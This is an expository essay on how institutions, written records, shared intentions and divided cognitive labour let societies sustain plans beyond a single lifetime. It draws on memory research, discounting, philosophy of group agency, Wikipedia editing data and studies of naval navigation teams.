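# How Institutions, Records and Shared Practices Let Societies Plan Beyond Individual Foresight

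## What limits one person's foresight, and what would count as a society planning further?

Long-term collective planning means preparing for, or working towards, something that will happen after most of a group's present members are dead. Examples include a village planting oaks for timber and a water authority sizing a reservoir for a city twice as large as the one it serves. Like anyone else, the people involved forget things, prefer money this year to money next year, and often die before anyone can check whether they were right. Yet some groups have kept usable records for centuries, or continued a project for longer than any one person could live.

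Research on how societies plan beyond individual foresight comes from psychology, economics, anthropology, history, philosophy and political science. Much of it concerns institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles that outlive the people who fill them. An institution may have a formal organisation, as a court does, or may simply be a custom about who can graze which meadow. A convenient measure of a person's or group's foresight is the time horizon, which is how many years away an event can be and still affect what they do.

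### What one mind can hold

A person planning in their head has to keep the plan's parts in working memory, the small store of information they can hold and manipulate at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven chunks, or groups of items that memory treats as one, such as the letters IBM. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, later work by Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four, and the contents last only 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* shows that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, but both capacity estimates are small.

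Grouping items raises the limit somewhat. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, showed people three items of one kind, such as colours, followed by up to nine more items, and then asked them to recall everything in order. Recall of the first three items fell as the total number of items rose, and it was slightly worse when the same six items came in four sets rather than two. Only the number of sets should have mattered if people could pack each set of three into a single chunk, and only the number of items if they could not chunk at all. Since both mattered, people form chunks on the spot, but incomplete ones.

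Planning requires more than stored information. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) describe it as using an internal model of the environment to mentally simulate the consequences of possible actions several steps ahead. They measured it with a larger version of noughts and crosses, played on a board of four rows by nine columns, in which the first player to get four in a line wins. The game has roughly 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorise. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, explores promising continuations, drops poor ones and occasionally overlooks something, as people do. Planning depth is the number of moves, counting both players', in the best line of play in the tree of possibilities that the fitted model builds.

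The estimated planning depth was four to six moves. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained about a quarter of a move per session, and 1,000 users of a phone app also planned deeper with experience. The estimate is probably too high, because the later moves in these plans are loose and the estimated depth dropped when the researchers gave the model a more human rule for when to stop thinking. Novices may plan even less deeply. The finding in the title of *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* is that people facing an unfamiliar game run quick, shallow simulations, in contrast to the roughly five-move search that fits practised players.

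The laboratory work shows that a person working unaided can check only a small part of a plan with hundreds of dependent parts. The rest has to be kept in documents, by other people or in habits. Even one person with pencil and paper can overcome much of the problem. These findings don't set a limit in years, because a single step can be a move in a game or the planting of a forest.

### How far ahead people look

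The evidence for limits in years is weaker and comes mostly from surveys. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, asked 572 people from 24 countries how far off "the future" is. The average answer was 15 years and the median was 10. Respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark", in the researchers' word, at around 15 to 20 years. In the same survey, respondents could clearly picture only the next two to five years (Tonn and Conrad 2007, *Thinking about the future*). The sample grew out of the researchers' own email contacts. Three quarters of respondents were American, and nearly half held a postgraduate degree. Such people probably look further ahead than most, which would make the figures for people in general lower, but this is a guess.

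A larger American survey points the same way. In the Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don’t Think about the Future* (2017), 53% of 2,818 adults said they rarely or never think about something 30 years away. For ten years the figure was 36%, and for five years it was 27%. The survey recruited people through Facebook and Twitter, so its percentages should not be read as national figures. Three quarters of the older respondents rarely or never thought 30 years ahead, which makes sense if people think only about as far ahead as they expect to live. Having children or grandchildren made no significant difference.

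People care about a much more distant future than they can imagine. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked 499 Americans, chosen by quota to resemble the population, to place each of the next 50 generations, defined as 25 years each, inside or outside their circle of moral concern. On average, respondents' concern extended 28 generations, or 700 years, and they wanted elected officials to consider about 16 generations, or 400 years. A second sample of the same size, asked to predict other Americans' answers, underestimated both figures, at 21 and 13 generations.

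Answers varied widely around these averages; the standard deviation for the 28 generations was 21. Saying in a survey that one cares about the year 2700 also requires no sacrifice. Still, Tonn and Conrad's respondents, who could barely picture the next decade, also favoured active planning for periods more than 100 years away. Short horizons do not seem to come from simple indifference, since people say they want somebody to plan for times they cannot imagine themselves.

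### Discounting

People who can picture a distant benefit may still discount it, meaning that they value it less because it arrives later. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums such as $500 now or $550 in a year. They found discounting, and several inconsistencies associated with it, across the whole sample. A typical inconsistency is to take $500 now over $550 in a year, but to wait for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now, although the proportional gain is the same. People on lower incomes did not choose significantly differently from others, but choices varied with a country's inequality and wider financial circumstances. That suggests impatience is partly a response to surroundings. However, the delays were short and the money was for the chooser, so the study is only indirect evidence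 of what people would do for strangers a century away.

Economists who compare costs and benefits over long periods use a fixed yearly rate, and their reasons go beyond impatience: money invested now can grow, and later generations may be richer. A benefit B that arrives after t years, discounted at a rate r, has the present value

B / (1 + r)^t.

Discounting at 5% a year for a century divides a benefit by 1.05^100, about 131.5, so a $1,000 benefit to someone in a hundred years justifies spending $7.60 today. At 2% it justifies spending $138, and at 7% it justifies $1.15. Governments fight over the rate because small changes in it make very large differences over such periods. US guidance for federal agencies issued in 2023 lowered the central rate from 3% to 2% and replaced an older 7% rate with a different method of accounting for investment, according to the journal article *Circular A-4*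 (2025). *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

### A river town

Lifespan also limits foresight, even for a patient person with a perfect memory. Suppose a river town has a 1 in 150 chance of a ruinous flood each year, whatever happened the year before.

A resident who lives 70 years has a (149/150)^70, or about 63%, chance of never seeing a flood, and a 37% chance of seeing at least one. Most residents will therefore die believing, from their own experience, that the river is harmless. The chance of seeing exactly one flood is 70 × (1/150) × (149/150)^69, or about 29%. These residents know that a flood can happen, but they cannot judge from one flood whether to expect the next in 50 years or in 500. Only the remaining 8% see two or more floods, and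 so observe at least one interval between them.

A record kept for 600 years would contain about four floods. Chance would often make it two or six, so the record gives only a rough idea of the rate. But it has a 91% probability of containing at least two floods, against 8% for the resident. This arithmetic shows only that most townspeople would learn nothing from experience alone. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether real townspeople move uphill after a flood, and for how long.

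The town then discounts whatever future losses it does know about. Suppose a flood does $150 million of damage, so that the average loss is $1 million a year, and a wall would stop every flood forever and need no upkeep. If the townspeople care only about average losses, they should pay at most $1 million divided by the discount rate for the wall.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 due in 100 years | Most the wall is worth | Share of that value arising after the first 70 years |
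|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $138 | $50 million | 25% |
| 3% | $52 | $33 million | 13% |
| 5% | $7.60 | $20 million | 3% |
| 7% | $1.15 | $14 million | 1% |

The last column matters most for long plans. At 5%, nearly the entire case for the wall depends on people now alive, so the town could ignore everyone born later without changing its decision much. At 2%, a quarter of the case depends on what happens after 70 years. A low rate gives later residents some weight in the calculation, but it does not make anybody build the wall.

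### Institutions as rules and as communities of minds

If no resident lives long enough to learn how the river behaves, something other than a resident, such as an institution, has to preserve that knowledge. Economists usually treat institutions as "rules of the game", which change what each person gains or loses by an action. Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021), in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, give an example from Nepal, where villages ration irrigation water. When someone breaks the rules, the villagers pen one of the offender's cows in the middle of the village. Everyone knows whose cow it is, and anyone may milk it until the owner pays a fine to get it back. A related school identifies institutions with stable patterns of behaviour, such as driving on the left because everyone else does. Currie and colleagues sensibly keep both ideas, since a ban on building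 near the river does little if each resident expects the others to ignore it.

In *Institutions as Robust and Resilient, Dynamic, Human, Time-Travelling, Cognitive Communities*, the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara describes institutions as networks of collective memory, shared stories and distributed decision-making, rather than as rulebooks. "Time-travelling" refers to mental time travel, the capacity to recall past events and imagine future ones, which he says people exercise together as well as alone. On his account, this gives members a "cognitive surplus", mental capacity that they have jointly and would lack separately. This is more a proposal for a research programme than a tested theory, and researchers would need a way to measure the surplus before they could say which institutions have it.

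The two accounts explain different things. Rules explain how a town can keep its low ground empty when nobody remembers the last flood, because anyone who builds there is fined. They do not explain how the town knew where to draw the line, or who would notice that the river had shifted and the line should move. That requires people who observe, remember and argue, and some way of passing on their conclusions. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational foundations of the human world* that writing stores past decisions outside anyone's head, which spares later generations from solving the same problem again. A flood mark cut into a church wall preserves knowledge in a similar way, provided that somebody can still read it.

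### Planning and adaptation

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or form judgements better than its members could alone. It does not imply planning. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which some sticklebacks had learned the way to a feeding place and others had learned to swim through a small hole to reach the food. Shoals with both kinds of fish got more of their members to the food, and faster, than shoals with only one kind. They could do this without any fish planning for the shoal.

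Planning is choosing present actions by representing a future state and the steps that lead to it. Adaptation is improvement by keeping what has worked, which doesn't require anyone to represent the future. Whiten and colleagues report a clear case of adaptation in homing pigeons. Experimenters let two birds fly home together many times, replaced one with a naive bird, and then kept replacing the more experienced bird in each new pair. The routes became steadily more direct, although the later pairs contained neither of the original birds. Each pigeon was trying to get home, but none was trying to improve the route for its successors. When people moved bighorn sheep to unfamiliar country, in some cases as much as two centuries ago, the sheep at first failed to follow the spring growth up the mountainsides. Their descendants recovered the skill over decades and generations.

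Adaptation can therefore produce long-run improvement that looks designed. It can also work on whole societies. Currie and colleagues note that an institution may spread because groups that have it absorb their neighbours, because others copy it, or because people migrate towards it. Suppose ten towns are built along a valley, some on high ground and some on low, for reasons unrelated to flooding. After enough floods only the high ones remain, and a visitor might think their founders had planned for floods.

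Adaptation's weakness is that it needs trials. Pigeons fly home repeatedly and sheep face the spring every year, but the river town gets one ruinous trial in 150 years and may not survive it. A hazard that has never struck provides no trials, so adaptation can protect against it only as a by-product of something else.

### Memory, forecast and commitment

Long-term thinking involves several abilities, and a society can have one without the others. Its memory horizon is how far back its usable evidence reaches. Its forecast horizon is how far ahead it can predict better than a simple baseline, such as the assumption that the next 50 years will resemble the last 50. Its commitment horizon is how long it keeps acting on a decision after the people who made it have gone.

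In the river town, these could easily have very different lengths. The archive may go back 600 years. The town can't use it to forecast the year of the next flood, but can use it to beat the baseline in predicting how often floods come, as long as the river behaves as it did. If farmers upstream clear the forests, the forecast horizon may shrink to a few decades while the archive stays the same length. The council's resolve to keep the flood plain empty might last only until the next housing shortage.

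A long plan needs foresight, commitment and memory, because losing any one of them ruins it in a different way. A town with good records and good hydrologists but no commitment will allow houses to be built where it knows they will flood. A town that keeps its commitment but loses its foresight will go on repairing a wall beside a channel that the river left a century ago. The need for memory is less obvious, since a physical model of the river might replace some of the missing centuries of observation. But memory also has to preserve the plan itself, because successors who inherit a strip of empty land with no explanation will think it is a good place to build.

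The horizons can differ in length, and a plan does not always fail at the shortest one. For example, a taboo on building below a certain stone can protect people who have forgotten the flood that led to it. Their commitment has outlasted their memory, and the taboo works until circumstances change and someone has to decide whether the stone is still in the right place.

### Telling a plan from luck

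A society plans further than its members when it acts on a representation of a future further away than any of them looks ahead. Given the surveys, that future could be as little as 20 years away. A stricter and more useful threshold is a full lifetime, say 70 years, because one stubborn person might sustain a shorter plan alone. The evidence below does not have to settle the philosophical question of whether a group can itself hold a plan or whether this is shorthand for what its members intend.

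A society's long survival is weak evidence that it planned ahead. If a hundred towns on separate rivers had no defences and each faced a 1-in-150 risk of a ruinous flood every year, each town's chance of going 300 years without one would be (149/150)^300, or about 13%. About thirteen towns would escape through luck alone, and they would be the ones with old buildings for tourists to visit. An institution's long life doesn't show that it serves a purpose either. Currie and colleagues observe that some institutions have no clear function and others do harm. The administrations that Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up in Latin America sent wealth to Europe and went on hindering the region's economies long afterwards. Institutions like these can persist through lock-in, where people keep an arrangement because it is hard to leave, even though a better one exists.

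Better evidence of planning starts with a dated statement of the aim, made before the outcome, such as a charter, a drawing, or a budget line for work that nobody then in office would see finished. Purposes that appear only in later histories are suspect, because people can easily read foresight back into a success. The project's cost should also be hard to explain by quick returns. A wall that doubles as a road and a market pays for itself at once, so it isn't evidence that its builders were concerned about the next century.

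The most telling sign that a society is still planning is probably how successors responded when conditions changed. If the river moved and the town moved its wall, with minutes that refer to the old flood marks, then somebody was still pursuing the original aim. People merely repeating a custom would have repaired the wall where it stood. This test is demanding, and many arrangements will pass it for some generations and fail it for others.

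Whether a society planned is a separate question from whether its plan worked. A town that prepared carefully for a flood still planned, even if a larger one flooded it anyway. Showing that planning helped would require comparing towns that faced the same hazard with and without it, including the towns that disappeared.

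## Can a group have a plan of its own?

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have a plan of its own. A town that moves its wall when the river moves seems to be pursuing an aim set by its founders, even after they have died. But a town has no brain, and "the town plans to keep the river out" may be only shorthand for what some living residents want. The disagreement matters for long projects because a plan that exists only in people's heads should end when those people die.

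### From one person's plan to a shared one

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds his theory of how people plan together from the plans of one person. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), he gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial because it settles the destination but not how to get from the airport to her house. People leave such gaps because they can't work out every detail in advance and will often know more later. The plan still guides the traveller, who now needs a ticket to Boston and can ignore tickets to Paris.

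Three norms make partial plans useful. A planner should fill in the necessary steps in time (means-end coherence), avoid plans that cannot all succeed (consistency), and not reopen a decision without new information (stability). These norms let someone who can keep only a few things in mind coordinate their actions over months.

Bratman thinks that people who can plan like this need only a few additions to plan with others. Two travellers share an intention to go to Boston together if:

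- each intends that they both go;
- each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which excludes kidnapping the other;
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they adjust to one another on the way;
- each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal;
- all of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Coordination then follows from each person keeping their own plans consistent. If one traveller struggles with the luggage, the other has a reason to help, because their own plan is for both to arrive. The two can have different reasons for going. Bratman argues that each can intend the joint trip without controlling what the other does, because each will continue if the other does, and so each can be confident that continuing to intend the trip will help bring it about.

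He claims only that these conditions are enough for acting together, so people may also do it in other ways. His 2014 book, *Shared Agency*, also limits the theory to small groups of adults in which nobody has authority and the participants "remain constant over time". A project that lasts for centuries meets none of those restrictions.

### Rules and roles

Bratman extended the theory to institutions in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). Roth (2023) explains in a review of the book that the extension relies on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. A social rule is a regular pattern of behaviour that people also treat as a standard, criticising those who depart from it. For Bratman, this means that they share a policy of following the pattern. Not everyone in a large institution has to share the policy. Those who do form the rule's "kernel", and those who comply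 for other reasons, such as avoiding a penalty, form its "penumbra".

Some rules are about other rules. They determine who may make decisions and what happens when decisions conflict, and so create offices and authority. Suppose that a council, following its rules of procedure, resolves to build a sea wall. Its engineers start looking for stone, and its planners stop approving houses on the route. The resolution now does for the council what an intention does for a person, and Bratman holds that this is enough to make it the council's own intention. Brown (2025) points out in *Bratman on institutional agency* that, unlike the intention two travellers share, the council's intention can outlast a change of members.

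Bratman accepts the surprising consequence that an institution can intend something for no reason of its own. In his example, a company decides to send medical supplies to a country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, and others want to keep promises to donors or comply with the law. The company doesn't have to choose between these reasons. Brown objects that we judge institutions by their reasons, and that a firm adopting a green policy for the sake of the environment deserves praise that a firm doing so to attract green customers does not. The stated reason can't settle the matter, since it may be public relations. Hindriks (2023), in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, suggests that if institutions can act for no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so.

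Councillors can agree to build a sea wall even if one fears floods, another wants construction jobs and a third wants a road along the top. The wall is easier to start because they don't have to agree on a reason for it. But if the sea retreats, their successors won't be able to tell whether the wall has lost its purpose, because the council never had a single purpose for it.

### Three councillors and a sea wall

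The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a different argument for taking group agents seriously, starting from a voting puzzle they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three councillors agree that the town should build a new sea wall if and only if the sea will come over the current wall and a new one would hold.

| Councillor | Will the sea overtop the wall? | Would a new wall hold? | Build? |
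|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is perfectly consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts both premises, accepts that they justify building, and votes not to build.

The council could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. It would then build a new wall, even though Ben and Cora oppose it. Or it could vote only on building, and refuse. To explain the refusal consistently, it would have to deny either that the sea will overtop the current wall or that a new wall would hold, and two of the three councillors believe each of these claims. Because the three majority verdicts are inconsistent, the council must either reverse one, and so hold a view that most of its members reject, or leave a question unanswered, which gives later councils less to base their plans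 on.

The dilemma can arise without contrived votes. If three councillors decided each premise by tossing a coin, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 9%, and the figure would approach 25% as the council grew. Real councillors don't toss coins, so these figures don't show how often the dilemma occurs in practice. Changing the voting system would not entirely remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their proof that no procedure can guarantee a full and consistent set of group judgements if it meets some modest conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent views that members bring, give members equal weight, and decide every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

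Time makes the dilemma harder to avoid. A council might accept in 1990 that the sea will overtop the wall, accept in 2005 that a new design would hold, and vote in 2020 on whether to build. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that professes purposes will meet the dilemma and will have to impose reason on its judgements as a group rather than leave it to each member. In this example, the council of 2020 must either treat the earlier resolutions as premises or rescind them. Pettit thinks that a group that disciplines itself in this way is a subject in its own right, though he denies that this requires a higher spirit that absorbs the members' minds. Such a group does need organisation. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay by List, contrasts expert panels and courts, which have procedures for reaching a joint judgement, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which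 has none.

### The individualist reply

András Szigeti and Seumas Miller object that all the reasoning in such cases happens in the members' heads, according to the *Social Institutions* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who commit themselves to a procedure sometimes get results they did not expect or want. A voter who accepts the victory of a candidate she opposed is in the same position, and we do not conclude from this that the electorate has a mind.

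Kirk Ludwig explains how statements about institutions might be shorthand for statements about people. On his view, the US Supreme Court is the group of everyone who is ever a member, and what the Court does at a given time is what its justices at that time do. "The Supreme Court", like "the President", picks out different people in different years. "The council planned a wall in 1920" therefore means that the councillors of 1920 planned one, acting as councillors. Robert Rupert raises a related doubt about group minds in general. If the members' thoughts and the messages between them already explain what the group does, then a separate group thought adds nothing to the explanation.

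The individualists seem to be right about what a group's plan is made of, since the example of the three councillors contains only people, votes and an agreed way of counting them. But "the council plans to build" can't be short for "most councillors want to build", because under one of the procedures the council plans to build even though most councillors don't want to. A correct restatement of the council's plan has to include the procedure and the votes on the premises.

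A translation of the council's plan into facts about individuals may also have to include people outside the council. The philosopher Brian Epstein points out that a Supreme Court opinion depends on more than the justices' votes, because the Constitution and the Judiciary Acts give those votes their force. An individualist can add the people who drafted and accepted those laws, but the translation then covers a great many people, including many who are dead, and is no longer much of an abbreviation.

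### Wikipedia as a group mind

Perhaps group-level descriptions earn their place by explaining things that a list of individuals cannot. Philosophers often discuss cases of shared work, such as a crew navigating a ship, but Wikipedia is a better test for present purposes because its contributors keep leaving. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, studied nearly a million edits to 62 heavily edited pages, by about 224,000 users. He looked at reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work. After k edits in a row without a revert, the probability that the next edit is a revert was roughly

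p / (k + 1)^α,

where p is the probability immediately after a revert and α averaged about 0.5. After three peaceful edits the probability has therefore halved, and after eight it is down to a third.

DeDeo then modelled editing as a game in which each editor decides whether to revert by considering what the previous editor did and what the next is likely to do. If editors have simple beliefs about one another, the model predicts that the probability of a revert stays the same however long the peace has lasted. To match the data, DeDeo had to let editors' expectations of others and their liking for cooperation change together as the peace continued. Real editors had little chance to develop such finely tuned attitudes towards each other. More than half were active on a page for less than a day, and over 85% of the peaceful runs longer than one edit involved at least three people. DeDeo concludes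 that the beliefs and desires in his equation belong to the group.

Some facts about individuals did matter. Among people who had recently edited the page, the probability of a revert fell faster, roughly in proportion to 1/k. Recent use of the page's discussion forum made almost no difference. A model that included every conversation would be much more complicated but, for this purpose, hardly more accurate.

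DeDeo concedes that an account in terms of individuals is possible, though extremely unwieldy. That concession grants most of the individualist position. The pattern also has a more ordinary explanation. If pages alternate between heated and calm spells, long peaceful runs will come mostly from the calm ones, and the measured probability will fall with k even if nobody's attitude changes during a run. A simple law about a group is therefore weak evidence that the group has beliefs. Baumann (2024), in *The Social and the Individual*, defends a form of individualism that allows group-level explanations, which seems to be the most that the Wikipedia data can support.

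The pattern isn't a plan, because neither the editors nor the group pictures a calmer future page and chooses steps towards it. Like the pigeons' improving routes, it shows that a regularity can outlast the individuals who produce it. The council has a better claim to a plan, because its resolutions describe a future state and its procedures direct people towards it.

### When the authors are dead

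Suppose a town council resolved in 1920 to keep the sea out of the lower town for two centuries. Each generation was to raise the sea wall by an amount it chose. All the councillors who voted for this are now dead, and the town is still raising the wall.

Today's councillors can't share an intention with those of 1920 as two travellers can, because the dead cannot adjust to the living or keep an intention on condition that the living keep theirs. But a chain of overlapping groups may still connect them. The youngest councillor of 1920 served alongside people elected in 1940, who served alongside people elected in 1965, and each group could share the intention while it lasted. Roth calls Bratman's account of such persistence "Lockean", after John Locke's theory that a person stays the same through connected states of mind rather than an unchanging substance.

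Roth notes, though, that the chain does not put later generations under the same rational pressure as the original planners. Councillors are incoherent if they intend to raise the wall and neglect to buy stone, but not if they drop a wall that only dead people intended. If so, Roth suggests, the living may be "coping with rather than participating in" the institutions of earlier generations.

*Binding the Present and the Future* (2024) describes a stronger tie, treating projects that span generations as long-term joint commitments. It draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's plural subject theory, which holds that people who jointly commit themselves to something owe it to each other to do their part. The difficulty is that someone born in 1990 never committed to anything in 1920. Janna Thompson's *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity* discusses citizens who see themselves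 as maintaining a valued institution or continuing an earlier generation's struggle. It seems fair to say that these citizens share the project because they have taken it up, but their attitude can't bind neighbours who don't have it.

Many of the people who raise the wall will only be following orders, but on Jules Salomone-Sehr's account they can still be acting together. He argues that people act together whenever their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps to explain why they conform, even if they share no intention. A crew that adds a layer of stone because of a standing order is carrying out the plan of 1920, even if none of its members has thought about the sea. This account suits large organisations, whose collective action Scott Shapiro calls "massively shared agency", because many of their contributors don't care about the goal.

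A group's plan still needs people to carry it out. Stotts (2026), in *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, imagines a sports league which announces that doctors will attend every game and stop dangerous play. Everyone believes it, but the league never assigns a doctor. Stotts concludes that the new institution doesn't exist, because institutions consist of roles that people actually perform, copy from earlier holders and pass on. By the same reasoning, a wall inspectorate that appears only in the annual report doesn't exist as an institution either. Her account also allows an institution to outlast its plan, as when inspectors faithfully copy their predecessors' rounds although nobody remembers what they are looking for.

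Successors may also reinterpret what they inherit. *Institutional Genidentity* (Rust, 2023) asks how an institution can stay the same when all its rules have changed, and uses Nomic, a game invented by Peter Suber, as a model. Players of Nomic can amend any rule, including the rules about amendment. Eventually none of the original rules may be left, but the game is still the same one because each change followed the rules then in force. Constitutions can change this way too. Informal institutions change as people gradually reinterpret familiar examples. Elite Roman marriages were for building alliances and passing on property, and modern marriages are mainly for companionship, yet Rust argues that a continuous process connects them. *Institutional Identity* (Rust, 2019) makes a similar point about the English Crown, arguing that no single rule or function connects its early and recent stages.

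This explains how the council can stay the same council, but it isn't enough to preserve the plan. A series of lawful amendments could turn the wall fund into a promenade fund and then a parking fund. The plan survives only if successors still aim to keep the sea out, and do so because of the earlier decision. They can change almost everything else. The council of 1920 left the height of the wall open, much as the traveller to Boston left open the route from the airport, so a later council that sets the height is completing the plan.

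In harder cases, whether people are still following a plan depends on its aim. Moving everyone uphill might carry out a plan to keep people safe, but it would abandon a plan to keep the lower town dry. Sometimes the records don't show the aim, or the people who made the plan disagreed about it, and then those who inherit the plan have to decide what to take as its aim.

Simply obeying a plan, like obeying a taboo on building below a certain stone, works only until circumstances change. But if later generations are free to adapt the plan, they can also explain it away, because the people who made it are no longer alive to object. Abandoning a dead council's plan isn't irrational in itself, so the living need some other reason to continue, such as their own interests, a sense of obligation, or a legal arrangement that penalizes stopping.

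## How does dividing mental work let a group know more than any member?

A council that keeps raising its sea wall needs to know how high storms reach, whether the ground is sinking and how long the mortar lasts. Probably no councillor knows all three, but the council can still draw on this knowledge through a division of cognitive labour. This means splitting observation, memory and reasoning among people so that the group covers more than one person can. Someone then has to combine the results, and a group that does this badly may make a worse decision than its best-informed member would have made alone.

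### A ship's position every three minutes

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single system for working out where the ship is. In the open sea one person usually does this alone. Near port, as Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, explains, the calculations may exceed any individual's abilities, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine on a helicopter transport in San Diego harbour:

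1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read off their bearings, or compass directions.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.
4. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise the work and interpret the results.

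The navigation team has up to ten members and usually repeats the cycle every three minutes. No member is aware of everything happening. An observer has to find a landmark, read a number and report it without talking over anyone else, but doesn't need to know where the ship is. The plotter can work out the ship's position from the numbers without looking out of the window.

Tools simplify the work further. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, the crew can estimate the ship's speed by measuring how far it travels in three minutes and dividing by 100. This works for distances in yards and speeds in knots because a ship moving at one knot covers about 101 yards in three minutes. Later crews can use the rule without having to work out the conversion themselves.

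Hutchins argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. A group can have such properties without having a mind of its own, because what it can do depends partly on how its members communicate. The same ten people would struggle to find the ship's position if someone cut the intercom.

### Where the crew catches mistakes

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found that they made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them.

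The plotting method exposes many errors. Two lines on a chart usually cross even if one of them is wrong, so the crew takes three bearings. Three perfect lines would meet at a point, but real ones form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger. A three-degree error in reading the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away moves the line by about 190 metres.

Someone who notices a large triangle still has to work out what caused it. Crew members start with simple jobs such as taking bearings and later move on to processing the data, so they move through the jobs in the same order as the information does. Whoever receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone designed the career path for this purpose.

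In one example, a novice's ship lay west of a harbour at noon, and he had to work out how much further west it could sail and still return by 16:00. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, which would have been right only if the ship were already at that point. A more experienced colleague recognised the mistake. If the ship was, say, an hour from the harbour, it could sail out for another hour and a half and take two and a half hours to return. The wrong answer showed which part of the problem the novice had not understood.

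These safeguards have drawbacks. Some ships have an evaluator to check the work, and that person is then unavailable to help with the calculations. Crew members who can overhear one another catch more mistakes but face more distractions. Observers who treat bearings as strings of digits often miss implausible readings, but those who think about where the ship should be may see the reading they expect. Seifert and Hutchins know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

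Like a long-term project, the crew constantly loses experienced people and has to train their replacements while doing its job. Errors help with the training, because a correction teaches everyone who hears it. The crew also finds its errors before the ship hits anything. People planning for a distant date can't wait for the outcome either, but they can check whether independent observations agree. Such checks don't reveal errors that all the observations share. For example, if the chart showed all three landmarks too far east by the same distance, the lines would still meet, but too far east.

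Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a team that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a chaotic search for a new way to work, its members settled on a stable division of labour. It looked well designed, but it arose mostly as individuals adjusted to whatever they faced, rather than through planning, and it worked before any of them understood it. They could adapt this way because they had to find the ship's position again and again.

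### Knowing who knows

In less formal groups, people have to learn whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for what each member of a group remembers, together with the members' knowledge of who remembers what. A man who can't remember when his boiler needs servicing but knows that his wife does is almost as well off as if he remembered it himself.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested the idea in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), with 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their own partner, and others with someone from another couple. When the pairs could divide the task as they liked, the real couples remembered more than the strangers. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the real couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions disrupted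 the couples' existing division of labour. Managers who impose a new structure on an established department may do similar damage.

Communities can also spread knowledge among their members. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, report that a population of BaYaka hunter-gatherers in Congo collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues (2016) describe the underlying fieldwork in *Knowledge-sharing networks in hunter-gatherers and the evolution of cumulative culture*. To learn how people shared such knowledge, they asked 219 people in four camps how they used 33 plants, then checked whether each pair gave the same answer.

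Family members tended to share medicinal knowledge. The odds of two people reporting the same medicinal use were 61% higher if they were married and 57% higher if they were mother and child, but only 6% higher if they lived in the same camp. Marriage raised the probability of a match by only about seven percentage points, so these effects are smaller than the odds suggest. For plants involved in foraging or social rules, such as poisons for catching fish, living in the same camp raised the odds of a match by 84%, while blood relationship and marriage had no detectable effect. This makes sense because people fish with the rest of their camp, whereas a family can treat a cough on its own.

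Some of this knowledge is probably medically useful. Salali and colleagues found that 24 of the plants have known bioactive properties, and that mothers who used more plants against respiratory illness had children with a higher body mass index. But they had data on only 33 mothers and found no such link for digestive remedies.

Specialisation lets a group store more knowledge but makes each piece easier to lose. If 100 people can each remember ten remedies, the group can store 1,000 remedies with one holder each, or 333 with three holders each. Suppose that in every generation each holder has a one in five chance of dying before teaching anyone, and that any surviving holder trains enough people to restore the original number. Over ten generations, a remedy with one holder has a 0.8^10, or 11%, chance of surviving, while a remedy with three has a (1 − 0.2^3)^10, or 92%, chance. The group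 would end up with about 107 remedies if each had one holder and about 307 if each had three.

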